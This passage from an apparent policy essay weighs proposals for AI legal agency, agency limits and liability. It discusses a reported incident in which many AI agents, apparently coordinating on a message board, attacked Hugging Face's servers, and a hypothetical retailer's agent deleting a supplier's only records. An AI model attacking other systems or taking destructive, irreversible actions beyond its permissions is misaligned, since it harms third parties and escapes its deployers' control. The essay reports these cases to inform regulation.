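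Fourie would consider legal agency for a capable system whose persistent, autonomous behaviour is hard to detect and cannot adequately be traced to a human decision. This legal agency would add to the responsibility of developers and deployers without replacing it. Of these proposals, only Fourie's depends directly on the difference between the two pathways.

That dependence is a weakness in practice, because a court would have to find that no human decision adequately explained the behaviour, and developers would have a reason to support that finding. In its lawsuit over the July intrusion, California blames OpenAI's decisions about testing and supervision, although nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fourie also leaves open what a penalty would mean for an AI system. The system would have to pay any fine with money that a person or company had given it, much as with the proposed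 A-corps.

The typology also fits groups of agents awkwardly. It would put the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board in the same collective, non-human category as a corporation, but a corporation has registered owners and rules for making decisions. Calling that category conventional does not help a court decide whom to hold responsible for a group that nobody set up.

### The objection to regulating agency

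Most of these proposals treat AI systems as agents, which Rehak thinks diverts attention from the companies responsible. Rehak would rename "autonomous driving" to "automated driving", because people set the car's goals and rules. When a system fails to do its job, its manufacturer modifies it, as with any other tool.

Rehak's concern about responsibility applies most directly to giving AI legal agency, which could let a company blame the AI even if the law was meant to prevent this. A limit on agency is different because it would bind the developer, just as an emissions standard binds a carmaker without making the car responsible for pollution.

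Companies could still use a low score to excuse carelessness. If a retailer's agent scored below the legal ceiling and then deleted a supplier's only copy of its records, the retailer could cite the score as proof that it had been careful, even though the harm resulted from its decision to let the agent delete shared files. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by stating that a low score is no defence for careless permissions or poor supervision.

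In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the attack on Hugging Face was not a rebellion. They describe language models as "plot extenders" that continue a story already under way but cannot assess whether the plan still makes sense. On this view, the agents carried on because their intelligence was limited.

METR's findings only partly fit this account, because a few agents refused to join the attack, which is hard to explain if models can never question a plan. The disagreement also matters less for access rules than for theories of AI, because an agent that cannot recognise a bad plan should not have the passwords to another company's servers, whether the plan came from its user, its training or a message board.
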